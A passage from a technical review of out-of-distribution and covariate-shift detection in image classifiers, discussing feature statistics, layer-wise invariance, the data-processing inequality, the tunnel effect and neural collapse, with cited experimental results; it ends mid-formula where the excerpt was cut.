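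These experiments show that changing the statistics changes the style, but they include no detector and no ordinary images for setting a threshold. They also don't confine style to early layers. *Improved Style Transfer by Respecting Inter-layer Correlations* (2018) reports that the usual method matches Gram matrices at five depths, from the first group of convolutional layers to the fifth. Averaging over positions, as Gram matrices do, may therefore matter as much as depth.

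### Domain information in shallow statistics

*Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) plots the feature statistics of a ResNet classifier in two dimensions for each of its four groups of layers, called residual blocks. The images come from PACS, a collection of 9,991 pictures in seven classes and four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. The images cluster by style in the first three blocks and by class in the fourth.

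A plot of clusters is weaker evidence than a detection rate, and none of the four styles was new to the network, which had trained on all of them. But the paper also reports an experiment that changes the statistics directly. During training, MixStyle replaces each image's statistics with a random blend of its own and another image's, while keeping the label the same. This should help if the statistics describe style, and hurt if they describe the class. Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on three styles and tested it on the fourth, holding out each style in turn.

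| Blocks after which the statistics were blended | Average accuracy on the unseen style |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| First | 80.1% |
| First and second | 81.6% |
| First to third | 82.8% |
| All four | 75.6% |

Blending after the fourth block lowered performance by more than 7 points compared with stopping at the third. In a second task, matching photographs of the same person from different cameras, including the fourth block roughly halved performance. Zhou and colleagues explain that average pooling follows the fourth block, so the classifier receives the channel means directly and training makes them carry class information. Channel means therefore measure style only at some depths. The score proposed in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* relies on this by computing its style term from first-layer means and standard deviations.

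### Correcting the statistics after a corruption

Many networks contain batch normalisation, a step that subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation, both estimated on the training images. On those images, the outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the example above, halving the contrast would reduce the standard deviation from 28.3 to 14.1, but the network would still divide by 28.3, so the next layer would receive values half their usual size. Re-estimating the standard deviation on the low-contrast images would undo the change completely.

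Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this correction on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They kept the learned weights and recomputed only the normalisation statistics, using unlabelled images with the same corruption. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. When they used only eight images at a time and blended in the old statistics to steady the estimate, accuracy reached 48.6%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reported the same kind of improvement.

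Much of the damage from corruption lies in the means and variances of the channels, and the features the classifier needs are still present in the corrupted images. Correcting these statistics works only when many inputs share one shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, the correction lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The benefit also disappeared for a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, which suggests that a sufficiently varied training set may already cover such changes.

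They also measured how far the statistics had moved, using a Wasserstein distance, which for two Gaussians in one dimension is

$$W = \sqrt{(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2}$$

where *s* stands for the training images and *t* for the corrupted ones. Averaged over layers, a larger distance went with a higher error rate. This comes closer to detection, but it compares whole sets of images instead of scoring one image, and there were no unseen classes for comparison. Nor was the shift confined to the beginning of the network. It was largest in both early and late downsampling layers, the ones that reduce the grid of positions. A late layer receives what the early layers pass on, so a change that starts in the pixels can reappear there.

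### Which layers need retraining

Another way to locate a shift is to retrain one part of the network and see whether that restores the network's performance. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network on one dataset, then froze all but one block and retrained that block on a small labelled sample from a shifted dataset.

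| Shift | Best part to retrain | Accuracy, best part only | Accuracy, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with corruptions | First block | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| New subtypes of the training classes (Entity-30) | A middle block | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with its labels reversed | Last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% |

Their theory explains the first row for a two-layer network, $f(x) = v^\top\phi(Bx)$, where *B* and *v* are the first- and second-layer weights and φ is a ReLU. If a corruption multiplies the input by an invertible matrix *A*, replacing *B* with $BA^{-1}$ restores the original output, because $BA^{-1}Ax = Bx$. For example, doubling the first-layer weights corrects for halved contrast. Retraining only *v* may fail, since the frozen first layer can discard information that the corrupted input carries in unfamiliar directions. The proof does not cover random noise, because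 a fixed matrix cannot represent it.

The case of the hospital's new scanner is similar to Camelyon17, a set of medical images from several hospitals. The network used here was a vision transformer, whose first layer, the embedding, converts patches of the image into vectors. Retraining only the embedding gave an accuracy of 95.6% on the new hospital, compared with 92.3% for the whole network and 87.5% for the last three layers. On satellite images from different regions and years, retraining the last three layers worked better than retraining the embedding, with 44.9% compared with 36.0%.

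In a control experiment, Lee, Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of one block and then retrained each block in turn. Retraining the damaged block usually worked best by a wide margin, but when the noise was in the last layer, retraining the third block did slightly better (92.0%) than retraining the last layer (91.8%). Every shifted dataset kept the original set of labels, so the study includes no semantic shift in the sense used here. Its results link covariate shifts and relabellings to particular layers, but they don't show whether a distance in the same layer would flag a single image.

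### Detecting corruption from fine detail

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* scores single images without using a classifier or its layers. A Gaussian filter blurs each image $x$ to give a low-frequency part $x_L$, and subtracting this from the image leaves the fine detail, $x_H = x - x_L$. The paper defines a covariate shift as a change in $p(x_H\mid x_L)$, the distribution of detail given the blurred image, while $p(x_L)$ stays the same. In a semantic shift, $p(x_L)$ changes and $p(x_H\mid x_L)$ stays the same.

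This definition works for noise, which mostly adds fine detail, but it misclassifies some common changes. Brightening every pixel equally changes only $x_L$, so a brighter photograph of a dog counts as a semantic shift under this definition. Lowering the contrast changes both parts.

The method, CovariateFlow, uses clean images to train a normalising flow, an invertible network that can calculate the exact probability density of its input, here the density of $x_H$ given $x_L$. A low density should indicate an unusual image. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, low density detected Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 100% at all five severities. For reduced contrast, the AUROC fell from 31% at the mildest level to 0.5% at the most severe, where nearly every washed-out image got a higher density than the clean ones. Smooth detail is easy to predict, so it gets a high density even when it is abnormal.

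The remedy is to measure deviations in either direction. CovariateFlow standardises two quantities using their means and standard deviations on normal data: the log-density *L*, and *T*, the size of its gradient with respect to the pixels. It then adds the absolute deviations:

$$\text{score} = \left|\frac{L-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right| + \left|\frac{T-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right|$$

With this score, the AUROC rose to 96% for the most severe loss of contrast and stayed above 99% for severe noise. The Mahalanobis distance has the same advantage when applied to feature statistics, because squaring a deviation removes its sign.

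Averaged over all corruptions and severities, CovariateFlow reached an AUROC of 75% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The other generative models in the comparison reached at most 69% and 65%. CovariateFlow's results varied widely between corruptions. On the ImageNet subset, its AUROC was 91% for contrast but 55% for brightness and 52% for snow, both close to chance. In a test of the method's components on CIFAR-10, a flow trained on whole images reached 68% and one trained only on fine detail reached 66%, so the gain came from modelling how the detail depends on the blurred image.

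CovariateFlow also separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 90%, although it was trained without class labels. The two datasets differ in appearance as well as in class, so a detector can score well on this test without any information about what the images show.

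## How invariance builds up with depth

A change of style that moves the first layer's statistics has to pass through every later layer before it reaches the classifier, and some of those layers weaken it. A function *f* is invariant to a transformation τ if applying τ to the input leaves the output the same:

$$f(\tau(x)) = f(x)$$

Real networks are only approximately invariant, and only to certain transformations. A layer can be nearly invariant to small rotations and still respond strongly to blur.

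### Pooling, augmentation and labels

A convolutional layer alone is not invariant even to movement. If a dog in the image moves ten pixels to the right, so does its pattern in every channel. This predictable change is called equivariance. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) cites work that treats invariance as the special case of equivariance in which the output does not change.

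Many networks turn equivariance into invariance by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small group of positions. Suppose one row of a channel reads 5, 0, 0, 0. Taking the maximum of each pair gives 5, 0. If the image moves one position, the row becomes 0, 5, 0, 0 and the pooled result is still 5, 0. If it moves two positions, the pooled result changes to 0, 5. A second pooling layer, which takes the maximum of the two pooled values, gives 5 in all three cases, so stacking pooling layers widens the range of movements that don't change the output.

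Pooling over positions does little to make a network invariant to changes in lighting or colour. For these, engineers use augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image with the original label. Whenever an alteration makes the network's answer worse, the training loss rises, so training favours weights for which the alteration makes no difference. Augmentation may matter more than pooling even for invariance to movement, which pooling was meant to provide. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018) found that augmentation had the largest effect on this invariance, while the number of pooling layers and the filter size had only a secondary effect.

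Labels have a similar effect without altered copies, because the training photographs already show dogs in sun and shade under one label. For the simplest case, linear classifiers, Long and colleagues proved that a penalty on large weights removes directions that do not separate the classes.

### Invariance scores by layer

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, gave each unit a threshold that its activation exceeded for about 1% of random inputs. Above the threshold, the unit counted as firing. They then took the inputs that activated the unit most strongly, transformed them slightly, and recorded how often it still fired. The unit's score is

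$$S = \frac{L}{G}$$

where *L* is the firing rate on the transformed inputs and *G* the rate on random ones. With *G* at 0.01, a unit that fires for every transformed input scores 100, and one that fires at random scores 1. Dividing by *G* matters because a unit that always fires would otherwise look perfectly invariant.

The transformations came from artificial stripes and from videos of moving scenes. For a two-layer convolutional network, the average scores were:

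| Transformation | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes shifted | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Stripes rotated | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Movement across the frame (video) | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Rotation in depth (video) | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Some of the increase in invariance came from max-pooling, which was built into this network. In autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input and here had no pooling, invariance rose only modestly over three layers. The deeper layers lost a little invariance to movement and gained more to rotation. Adjusting the regularisation of a single-layer autoencoder changed invariance more than adding layers did. Both kinds of network learned without labels, and the tests did not include noise, blur or a new camera.

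*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a newer measure, based on how much an activation varies as the input is transformed. It works for single units, layers or whole networks. The paper applies it to rotation, scaling and translation, which are covariate shifts but not the kind a new hospital scanner causes.

### From training to late-layer invariance

The usual argument that late layers ignore covariate shift runs as follows:

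1. Training keeps information that predicts the labels.
2. Training discards nuisances that varied in the training data.
3. The nuisances in use resemble those that varied in training.
4. Late layers therefore respond little to the nuisances in use.

There is little to dispute in the opening premise, since a classifier must keep information about the labels to work, but a nuisance can predict the label too. In the coloured-digit dataset CMNIST, colour predicts the digit in the training images but not in the test images. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, froze a ResNet trained on such digits and fitted new linear classifiers to its layers, using images from the shifted distribution. The classifier on the best intermediate layer was 16.8 percentage points more accurate than the one on the penultimate layer. We would expect this gap if the last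 layers had favoured colour at the expense of shape.

Discarding a nuisance makes sense when it varies independently of the label. It is less obvious what happens to a nuisance that never varied, since the training loss does not depend on how the network would respond to a change in it. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that networks tend to lose these features as well. If every training image is a tissue slide from one pipeline, the slides' shared appearance carries no information about the class, and regularisation discourages the network from using capacity to represent it. A late layer might therefore not respond to a new sensor, even though training never included one. This could help classification, but it makes the change harder to detect.

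Their benchmarks are consistent with this. Classifiers trained on a single kind of image could have an FPR95 above 50% even on extreme shifts. DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied images without labels, had an FPR95 of 1.1% on images from other domains, but 81.2% on unseen classes from the same domain. Images from other domains differ in class as well as appearance, so the 1.1% does not measure covariate shift alone. The loss was incomplete, since in 38 of 40 train-test splits the part of the activations outside the dominant directions was still larger on average for OOD images than for ID images.

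The premise about nuisances in use is the weak one, because it fails for corruptions and sensors absent from training. Invariance to one nuisance does not generally protect against another. For example, the filter (−1, 1) from the previous section ignores added brightness but responds to noise. A network could learn such filters from photographs taken at many brightness levels and remain just as sensitive to noise.

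Schneider and colleagues found that unfamiliar corruptions shift the channel statistics of a trained network's late layers as well as its early ones. When Uselis and Oh repeated their comparison on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat the penultimate layer by 6.3 points. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 1.6 points. For vision transformers, the differences were +1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and −0.2 on CIFAR-100. They conclude that intermediate layers are generally less sensitive to distribution shifts than the penultimate layer, which is the reverse of what the argument predicts. However, they measured accuracy, and a layer can lose accuracy under a shift without its distances growing much.

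So the conclusion holds, at best, for nuisances like those in the training data. Whether a late layer's features change with the hospital's new scanner depends on the training images and on how the network happens to respond to images outside their range.

### The data-processing inequality

Whatever a network learns, no layer can add information about a shift. Let *P* be the distribution of ordinary inputs and *Q* that of shifted ones, and write $P_l$ and $Q_l$ for the distributions of the activations they produce at layer *l*. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of outcomes:

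$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

If *A* is the set of inputs that a detector flags, *P*(*A*) is its false alarm rate and *Q*(*A*) the share of shifted inputs it catches. TV is therefore the largest gap that any detector could achieve between the two. The data-processing inequality says that this gap cannot grow from one layer to the next:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{l+1},Q_{l+1}) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_l,Q_l)$$

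Any detector that reads layer *l* + 1 can be run at layer *l* by computing the next layer's activations and then applying the same rule. The best detector at layer *l* is therefore at least as good as the best one at layer *l* + 1. The same inequality holds for other standard divergences, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it applies to both semantic shift, such as an okapi, and covariate shift, such as a blurred dog.

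How, then, could a late layer be the better place to detect an okapi? The answer is that a distance is rarely the best possible detector. Suppose an early layer has 101 independent Gaussian activations, each with variance 1. One of them separates classes and the other 100 reflect nuisances. A new class shifts the class activation by 5, and a new camera shifts each nuisance activation by 1. Suppose also that a late layer keeps only the class activation. The squared Mahalanobis distances from the training mean are then:

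| | Ordinary inputs: mean (standard deviation) | New class: mean, AUROC | New camera: mean, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 101 (14.2) | 126, about 87% | 201, above 99.9% |
| Late layer | 1 (1.4) | 26, above 99.9% | 1, 50% |

The new class adds 25 to the squared distance at both layers, which is less than two standard deviations of the ordinary distances in the early layer and almost 18 in the late layer. The late layer has no extra information, since a detector that used only the class activation in the early layer would do equally well. But the Mahalanobis distance weights all 101 early-layer activations alike, so variation in the other 100 obscures the change in the class activation. Depth can therefore change which differences are large relative to the normal spread, even though it cannot add information.

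To produce this effect, a layer has to discard directions or transform the activations nonlinearly. An invertible linear layer, such as one that only rescales the activations, leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged because the covariance changes along with the points.

The inequality applies to the full activations, from which the network computes the next layer. In a ResNet, where some connections skip layers, it holds from the output of one residual block to the next. It does not apply to vectors pooled separately at each layer, because one layer's pooled vector does not determine the next layer's. For example, with the filter (−1, 1), halving the contrast changed the pooled mean only after the ReLU, even though the ReLU discards information.

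### Why an unseen class can stand out in a late layer

In that example, the new class differed from the old one along the direction that the late layer kept. Training gives a real network no reason to keep a direction for a class it has never seen, such as okapis. A common explanation for why detection still works is the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that deep networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) credits this hypothesis to Dietterich and Guyer (2022).

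Suppose a penultimate layer has three units, which respond to fur, snouts and wheels. Dogs average (3, 3, 0) and cars (0, 0, 4). A jellyfish has none of these features and produces, say, (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), which is a Euclidean distance of 3.8 from the nearer class mean, even though no unit responds to tentacles. A wolf, however, might produce (2.9, 3.1, 0), which is only 0.14 from the dog mean.

If this account is right, a late layer should also respond to some covariate shifts. An image of a dog behind a fence, or one so blurred that the dog's fur and snout disappear, lacks the familiar features just as the jellyfish does.

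To test detection of unseen classes that resemble known ones, Lang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on photographs of 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species. They grouped unseen species by the lowest level of the biological classification they shared with a training species. Detection was hardest for species in the same genus as a training species and generally improved for more distant relatives. In ensembles of five networks, the largest logit (low values suggest an unusual input) detected the same-genus species with an AUROC of 70% for birds and 78% for insects. The nearest-neighbour distance on penultimate activations reached 64% and 73%.

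Similar species also look alike in their pixels, so almost any theory of detection would predict this trend. The exception of plants and fungi is more informative. They are the most distant group, but they were harder to detect than animals outside the class of birds or insects. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear in the background of the training photographs, which would make them familiar.

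An extra training objective also changed the features directly. It rewarded the network for telling species apart, but penalised activations from which a linear classifier could identify the genus or any broader group. This should weaken the features that related species share. The objective moved unseen species further from their closest known relatives, and the nearest-neighbour AUROC for species of a familiar genus rose from 64% to 68% for birds and from 73% to 76% for insects. Detection of more distant groups got worse. The gains are small, but in the direction the familiarity hypothesis predicts.

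### The tunnel effect

If late layers keep mainly what separates the known classes, they should also be poor at telling new classes from one another. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Tunnel Effect* with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on one layer's activations. A probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 7 of 19 in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, and at layer 20 of 34 in a ResNet-34. In the remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, the number of directions with appreciable variance fell to roughly the number of classes as the activations for images of the same class drew closer together.

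They then trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100 that the network had not been trained on. In most experiments, the probes' accuracy peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, but using a dataset with more images and the same number of classes made little difference to tunnel length.

Deeper layers lose information about new classes, as the data-processing inequality permits, but this need not make those classes harder to detect. If a network trained on dogs and cars maps jellyfish and octopuses to the same point, far from both training classes, no probe at that layer can tell jellyfish from octopuses, but their distance from the training data still identifies both as new.

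The tunnel also depends heavily on the training set. For *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and measured the penultimate layer's accuracy on new classes and datasets as a percentage of the best layer's. In 39 networks it was below 80%, which the researchers count as a strong tunnel, and four networks had almost no tunnel. Increasing the number of classes from 10 to 100 greatly reduced the tunnel, even when the total number of images stayed the same. Depth also mattered, as a VGG-style network with 11 layers retained 89% on average, compared with 69% for one with 17.

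Augmentation with random crops and flips raised the share retained from 64% to 78%. It made the late layers more useful for unfamiliar classes even though it is meant to make a network discard nuisances, so invariance to a nuisance differs from general compression.

Harun and colleagues also probed eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had a weak one. Every network they trained on CIFAR had a tunnel. They suspect that this difference is why many OOD detectors that work on CIFAR fail on higher-resolution images, although they did not test any detectors.

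## Neural collapse and what it predicts for late-layer distances

As a network trains, its penultimate-layer activations for images of the same class move closer together and, with long enough training, approach a single point per class. This is called neural collapse. A late-layer distance compares each new input with these points, so collapse should affect which shifts it detects. However, the theory supports opposite predictions for each type of shift, covariate and semantic.

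### The four properties

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three families of networks on seven image datasets and continued training after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. The loss keeps falling in this phase because it depends on the probability given to the correct class. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the predicted label.

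Let *h* be the penultimate activations of an image, $\mu_c$ the mean of class *c*, $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes, and *C* the number of classes. Papyan and colleagues observed four tendencies:

1. Activations move towards their class mean, so the within-class covariance shrinks to zero: $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
2. The centred class means, $\mu_c-\mu_G$, become equally long and equally far apart. The cosine of the angle between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
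3. The classifier's weight vectors line up with the centred class means. If *W* holds the weights in its rows and *M* the centred means in its columns, $W^\top/\lVert W\rVert_F - M/\lVert M\rVert_F \to 0$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the overall size of a matrix.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean: $\arg\max_c (w_c\cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \lVert h-\mu_c\rVert$.

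The cosine in the second property is the lowest that *C* equally spaced directions can have. The squared length of the sum of *C* such unit vectors is $C + C(C-1)\cos\theta$, which can't be negative, so $\cos\theta \ge -1/(C-1)$. With three classes, the directions are 120° apart and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. With ten classes the angle is about 96°, and with 1,000 it is just over 90°. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

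Complete collapse takes prolonged training, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the same trends appear earlier, across many architectures. Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images without augmentation, and new images of the same classes may not collapse as far. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse failed on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and describes several settings in which stronger collapse on training images accompanied worse performance on test images.

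### Class separation before the last layer

A common measure of collapse compares the spread within classes with the spread between them:

$$\text{collapse ratio} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and † is a form of inverse that ignores directions in which the class means do not differ. A lower ratio means stronger collapse. For two classes with means at −1 and 1 on a line, the ratio is 0.5 if each class has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.00125 if the standard deviation is 0.05.

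In *A law of data separation in deep learning* (2022), He and Su found that each intermediate layer of a trained network multiplies this kind of ratio by roughly the same factor. If the factor were 0.7, ten layers would reduce the ratio to about 3% of its starting value. Theorists are still working on how collapse depends on a network's shape, as in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026).

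*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) cites several studies that found varying degrees of collapse in a network's last few layers. Like the tunnel effect, collapse in intermediate layers depends heavily on the training data. Choosing a layer just before the penultimate one therefore doesn't necessarily avoid collapse.

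### A smaller displacement divided by a smaller spread

Suppose the hospital's new scanner moves an X-ray's activations by some distance from where the old scanner would have put them. If collapse absorbs this change into the class point, the displacement becomes tiny and a late-layer distance should miss it. But the covariance Σ in the Mahalanobis distance is the same matrix as $\Sigma_W$, which collapse shrinks as well. Along one direction, with displacement δ and standard deviation *s*, the squared distance is

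$$D^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{s^2}$$

so it depends on which of the two shrinks more.

| | Displacement | Class spread | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before collapse | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Displacement shrinks more than the spread | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Both shrink equally | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Displacement shrinks less than the spread | 0.2 | 0.05 | 16 |

In the last row, the displacement is a tenth of what it was, but the squared distance has quadrupled from 4 to 16. If ordinary inputs followed a one-dimensional Gaussian distribution, 95% of them would have a squared distance below 3.84, so a score of 4 would be barely above that threshold and 16 would be far above it.

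The last row is plausible for a change that was absent from training. Gradient descent pulls the training images towards their class points, which also reduces their variation in brightness or pose. Images from the new scanner were not used in training, so their displacement may shrink less.

The same effect occurs in detectors that use a plain Euclidean or nearest-neighbour distance, even though these distances don't divide by a covariance. The detector's threshold comes from the distances of ordinary inputs, so if those distances shrink, the threshold does too.

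All this assumes that ordinary new images are as tightly packed as the training images. Suppose the class spread is 0.05 on training images but 0.2 on held-out ones. The squared distances of ordinary held-out images, divided by the training variance, would average 0.2²/0.05² = 16, so the new scanner's score of 16 would be unremarkable. A threshold set on training images would raise constant false alarms, and one set on held-out images would miss many images from the new scanner.

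### Where an unseen class lands

The four properties describe the training classes but don't determine where the network puts other inputs. Suppose three classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean is 100 for an unseen class at the centre and 75 for one halfway between two corners. With a standard deviation of 0.5, these values would be only 4 and 3, so collapse makes both unseen classes much easier to detect.

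But an unseen class might land 0.05 from a corner, a squared distance of 0.25. If the training classes were Gaussian, about 88% of their images would be further from the mean than that. This is feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same activations as familiar ones. Neural collapse concerns images of the same training class, and either can occur without the other. Feature collapse probably occurred in the network of Long and colleagues that learned all dog breeds as one class, since the neighbour distance at its penultimate layer could not separate unseen breeds from familiar ones.

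*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023) tries to prevent feature collapse through the design of the network. It combines residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, with spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch distances. If a block computes $x + g(x)$, and *g* multiplies distances by at most *L*, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert (x+g(x)) - (y+g(y))\rVert \ge (1-L)\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

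For *L* below 1, two different inputs can't be mapped to the same point, but the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With *L* = 0.5, eight blocks could reduce a difference to 0.4% of its original size. The bound also applies equally to differences caused by an unseen disease and by a new scanner, so a design that preserves the disease difference also preserves some of the scanner difference.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, fitting Gaussians to the activations of such a network detected unseen classes about as well as an ensemble of networks. The same method could not separate unfamiliar from familiar inputs in two older designs, LeNet and VGG. The paper also cites an earlier detector, built on a ResNet without these constraints, that reached an AUROC of only 74% when distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers.

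An unconstrained network can do better than that. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the Mahalanobis distance at its penultimate layer detected house numbers with an AUROC of 90%. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the unseen data, the same distance reached 56%, close to chance. CIFAR-100 doesn't include CIFAR-10's labels, though the paper gives that as the reason this pair is difficult. It has no class for dogs or cats, but it does have wolves and tigers, and the network may have mapped the unseen animals to the points of related classes like these. A public vision transformer, pretrained on a much larger collection of images and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 for the paper, reached 95% on the same pair, so feature collapse isn't inevitable even for similar classes.

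Ben Ammar and colleagues proposed a fifth property, that the mean of the OOD activations becomes perpendicular to every class mean as training proceeds. They saved networks at intervals during training on CIFAR-10 and found that the average cosine between the class means and the OOD mean stayed low or fell. But individual OOD images can lie close to a class mean even when their overall mean is perpendicular to all of them. Suppose the triangle lies flat at height 0 and an OOD dataset splits evenly among its corners, with every image 0.1 above the surface. The horizontal parts cancel, so the OOD mean is (0, 0, 0.1), which is perpendicular to all three class means, although each image is 0.1 from one of them. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their result for the mean does not carry over to every image.

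### Experiments that vary the degree of collapse

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, modified ResNets to rescale each penultimate activation vector to length one before the classifier during training. This L2 normalisation made neural collapse happen earlier and substantially improved OOD detection on the benchmark from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. It also improved the worst result among networks trained from different random starting weights. The benchmark uses datasets of other classes, such as house numbers, so it does not test covariate shift in isolation.

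Normalisation changed more than the degree of collapse, which makes it hard to say what caused the improvement. Without it, collapse pushes all the class means towards the same length. With it, the classifier sees only directions, and the original lengths are free to vary. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, emphasise this second effect, and obtained competitive detection after 60 epochs (passes through the training data) with a ResNet-18. Their 2022 paper had already cautioned that collapse was probably not the sole mechanism. (Later papers disagree even about what they found. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues cite them as showing that representations close to collapse harm detection, whereas their abstract links collapse to better detection.)

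Harun and colleagues controlled collapse more directly in networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They attached a two-layer projector to the end of each network and froze its weights in a simplex arrangement, which encourages collapse. In the main body of the network, the encoder, they added a training penalty that keeps activations apart:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log \min_{i\ne n} \lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i\rVert$$

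where $\bar z_n$ is an activation vector rescaled to length one and *N* is the number of images in the batch. As two neighbours approach each other, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the penalty grows without limit. They then tested detection on eight OOD datasets.

| Network | Collapse ratio, encoder | Collapse ratio, projector | FPR95, encoder | FPR95, projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 | 0.39 | 88% | 65% |
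| ResNet-18 | 1.76 | 0.34 | 86% | 70% |
| ViT-Tiny (a small vision transformer) | 5.77 | 2.75 | 91% | 83% |

The more collapsed activations were better for detection in all three networks, although even with the best of them the detector accepted about two-thirds of the OOD images. Across the layers of a VGG17, the correlation between the collapse ratio and FPR95 was 0.77. The less collapsed activations were better for training new classifiers to tell the unseen classes apart. For VGG17, the error rate was 42% with the less collapsed encoder activations and 66% with the projector activations.

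An encoder and a projector differ in depth as well as in collapse, so it is fairer to compare two projectors of the same depth. Replacing a trainable projector with the frozen one lowered the collapse ratio from 0.50 to 0.39 and FPR95 from 74% to 65%. However, stronger collapse did not always help. A frozen projector with one layer instead of two had a slightly lower ratio, 0.38, but an FPR95 of 87%. Doubling the width gave the lowest ratio, 0.32, and an FPR95 of 70%. In ViT-Tiny, too, the modified network was less collapsed than the ordinary version (2.75 against 2.47) but had a lower FPR95 (83% against 90%).

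These detection results use the energy score instead of a distance, but collapse brings the two closer together. The squared distance to a class mean is

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_c\rVert^2 - 2\,h\cdot\mu_c$$

If all activations have the same length, as in the normalised projector, and all class means have equal length, only the last term varies. If the classifier's weights also align with the class means, a high logit means a short distance. The result for energy may therefore also hold for Euclidean distance, though the Mahalanobis distance also depends on the covariance.

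Harun and colleagues deliberately excluded covariate shift. Their test classes are meant to be new, although one of the eight datasets, ImageNet-R, consists of artistic renditions and so also changes the style. Their experiments support the prediction that collapse helps to detect many unseen classes, but can't show whether a displacement caused by blur or a new scanner shrinks faster than the class spread.

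More recent work gives further reason to doubt that tighter classes are always better. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls activations towards their class centres, harmed OOD detection, while L2 normalisation combined with a Mahalanobis distance on features from several scales worked better. The penalty may have done harm by pulling in unseen classes along with the known ones. For example, if an unseen class's distance from the nearest mean falls from 2 to 0.1 while the class spread shrinks only from 0.5 to 0.1, its squared Mahalanobis distance falls from 16 to 1.

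*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes detectors' failure to notice simple geometric structure to collapse, which concentrates activations in a few directions. Its method separates these leading directions from the rest. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, presented in 2026, found feature collapse in networks trained with normalised logits and added a loss term so that training accounts for distances between features.

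### Scores built on collapse

If the known classes occupy only a few directions, the share of an activation vector that lies along those directions can serve as a score. Ben Ammar and colleagues find the leading principal directions of the training activations, project *h* onto them with a matrix *P*, and compute

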